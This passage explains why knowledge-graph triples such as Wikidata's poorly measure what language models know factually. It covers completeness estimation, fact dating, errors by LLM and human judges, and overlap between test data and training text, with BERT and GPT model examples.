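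Other facts are inherently vague. Razniewski and colleagues point out that Albert Einstein played the violin as a hobby, but that it is unclear whether his walks also count. No list of his hobbies can be complete, so no test can measure how many of them a model knows.

Causes and procedures lose even more when they are written as triples. A triple can record a person's cause of death, but not the chain of events behind it or how confident the doctors were. Instructions for isolating radium have to give the order of the steps and what to do if one fails. Someone could split them into hundreds of triples, and a model might know each one without being able to put the steps in order. Tests based on triples therefore provide little evidence about whether a model has this kind of knowledge.

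### Choosing relations and dates

One remedy is to test only relations for which the graph is likely to be complete. Everyone has exactly one place of birth, so if the graph correctly lists Marie Curie's, any other city is wrong. For relations with several objects, researchers can look for signs of completeness, such as a list that has stopped growing or an entity with a long Wikipedia article. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, 2016) combined such signs and could predict completeness for some relations with up to 100% precision. Razniewski and colleagues report that the combined method worked well for nine of ten relations but poorly for spouses.

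Researchers can also estimate how many entities a graph lacks. If the graph has $D$ members of a class, recent edits involved $n$ of them, and $f_1$ of these appeared in only one edit, the estimated true number is

$$
\hat{N} = \frac{D}{1 - f_1/n}.
$$

For example, if a graph lists 900 mountains and 20 of the 200 recently edited ones appeared only once, the estimate is $900/0.9 = 1{,}000$, so the list is about 90% complete. In tests on Wikidata, such estimates approached the true number for five of eight classes. The estimates can't replace $c$ in the formula for precision, because a model may mention famous mountains far more often than obscure ones.

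Restricting the test would reduce marking errors but also narrow what the test measures. The restriction would exclude relations such as "notable work", which is among the most common in the GPT-4.1 graph and has no clear point at which its list of correct answers is complete.

Dating each fact helps track changes over time. *AKEW* (2024), a benchmark for knowledge editing, groups Wikidata triples by subject and relation and sorts the objects by start time. A fact has changed if its latest object differs from the one current on a chosen date in 2021. A tester could use the same method to find the answer that was correct before a model's training cutoff, or could put a year in the question. Sorting can't recover a change that nobody recorded, such as Roku's move. *ODKE+* (2025) addresses this by rechecking an entity's facts whenever its Wikipedia page changes.

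### Web evidence and the errors of judges

Checking statements against web text avoids some of the graph's gaps, but silence remains a problem. In Saeed and Razniewski's test of GPT-5-mini's articles, 68.4% of the claims were true, but most of the others were unverifiable and only 1.2% were false. Without the unverifiable claims, the share of true ones is

$$
\frac{68.4}{68.4 + 1.2} \approx 98\%.
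$$

The true accuracy probably lies between the two figures.

The judge model in that test also made mistakes. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with about 88% to 94% of the "true" and "unverifiable" ones. The "false" verdicts were less reliable. The reviewer considered only 24 of the 99 claims false, so at least 9 of the 33 "false" verdicts were wrong, as were at least 3 of 10 in a smaller sample based on other websites. The reviewer was asked to agree or disagree with the judge, which may have raised the agreement rate.

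Human judges also disagree. When the annotators and researchers in the BERT study chose among five ratings, they agreed on 69% of the statements. Agreement rose to 94% when they only had to separate true or plausible statements from the rest.

If the error rates are known, a tester can estimate their effect. At the acceptance rates of Giordano and Razniewski's judge, 91.5% for triples from Wikipedia and 2.2% for altered ones, a model with 80 true statements out of 100 would score

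$$
0.80 \times 0.915 + 0.20 \times 0.022 \approx 0.74.
$$

This is much closer to the truth than the 48% from the incomplete graph. However, the rates come from triples that had good evidence. The judge would probably reject more true statements about obscure subjects.

### Overlap with the training text

A high score against Wikidata is weaker evidence of broad knowledge if the model learned from the same material. Wikidata and Wikipedia share many facts, and most models train on Wikipedia. Ghosh and colleagues found over 100,000 triples in GPT-4.1's graph that give file names for logos, cover art or signatures. These names probably come from Wikipedia or Wikidata, so GPT-4.1 has apparently memorised some of this material in detail.

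The choice of subjects can strengthen this effect. LAMA's subjects all have Wikipedia pages, while Veseli and colleagues also tested BERT on a random sample of Wikidata. The table shows the share of facts that BERT could answer while keeping 90% of its answers correct:

| Relation | LAMA | Random sample of Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% |
| Official language | 37% | 25% |
| Headquarters | 52% | 4% |
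| Capital | 60% | 1% |
| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% |

Wikipedia explains only part of the gap, because almost half of the triples in the random sample have objects longer than one token, which BERT can't produce here, and LAMA has no such triples. The small drop for native languages fits the suspicion that BERT infers them from people's names.

Whether the overlap is a fault depends on what is being tested. A test of how well a model retains what it has read needs facts from its training text, while a test of how much it knows about the world also needs facts from elsewhere. An error in the model, Wikipedia or Wikidata can spread to the others, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation. Similarity to Wikipedia doesn't measure accuracy either. In Saeed and Razniewski's comparison, GPT-5-mini's articles were more factual than those of Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, although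 their wording was only about half as similar to Wikipedia's.

Wikidata's mistakes could help trace where a model's answers come from. Li found that Wikidata dated Makran Medical College to 2015, while Wikipedia gave 2017. A model that answers 2015 may have learned the date from Wikidata or a site that copied it, while an answer of 2017 suggests another source. One answer could be a guess, but a model that repeats many of Wikidata's errors probably learned from the same graph the tester is using to grade it.
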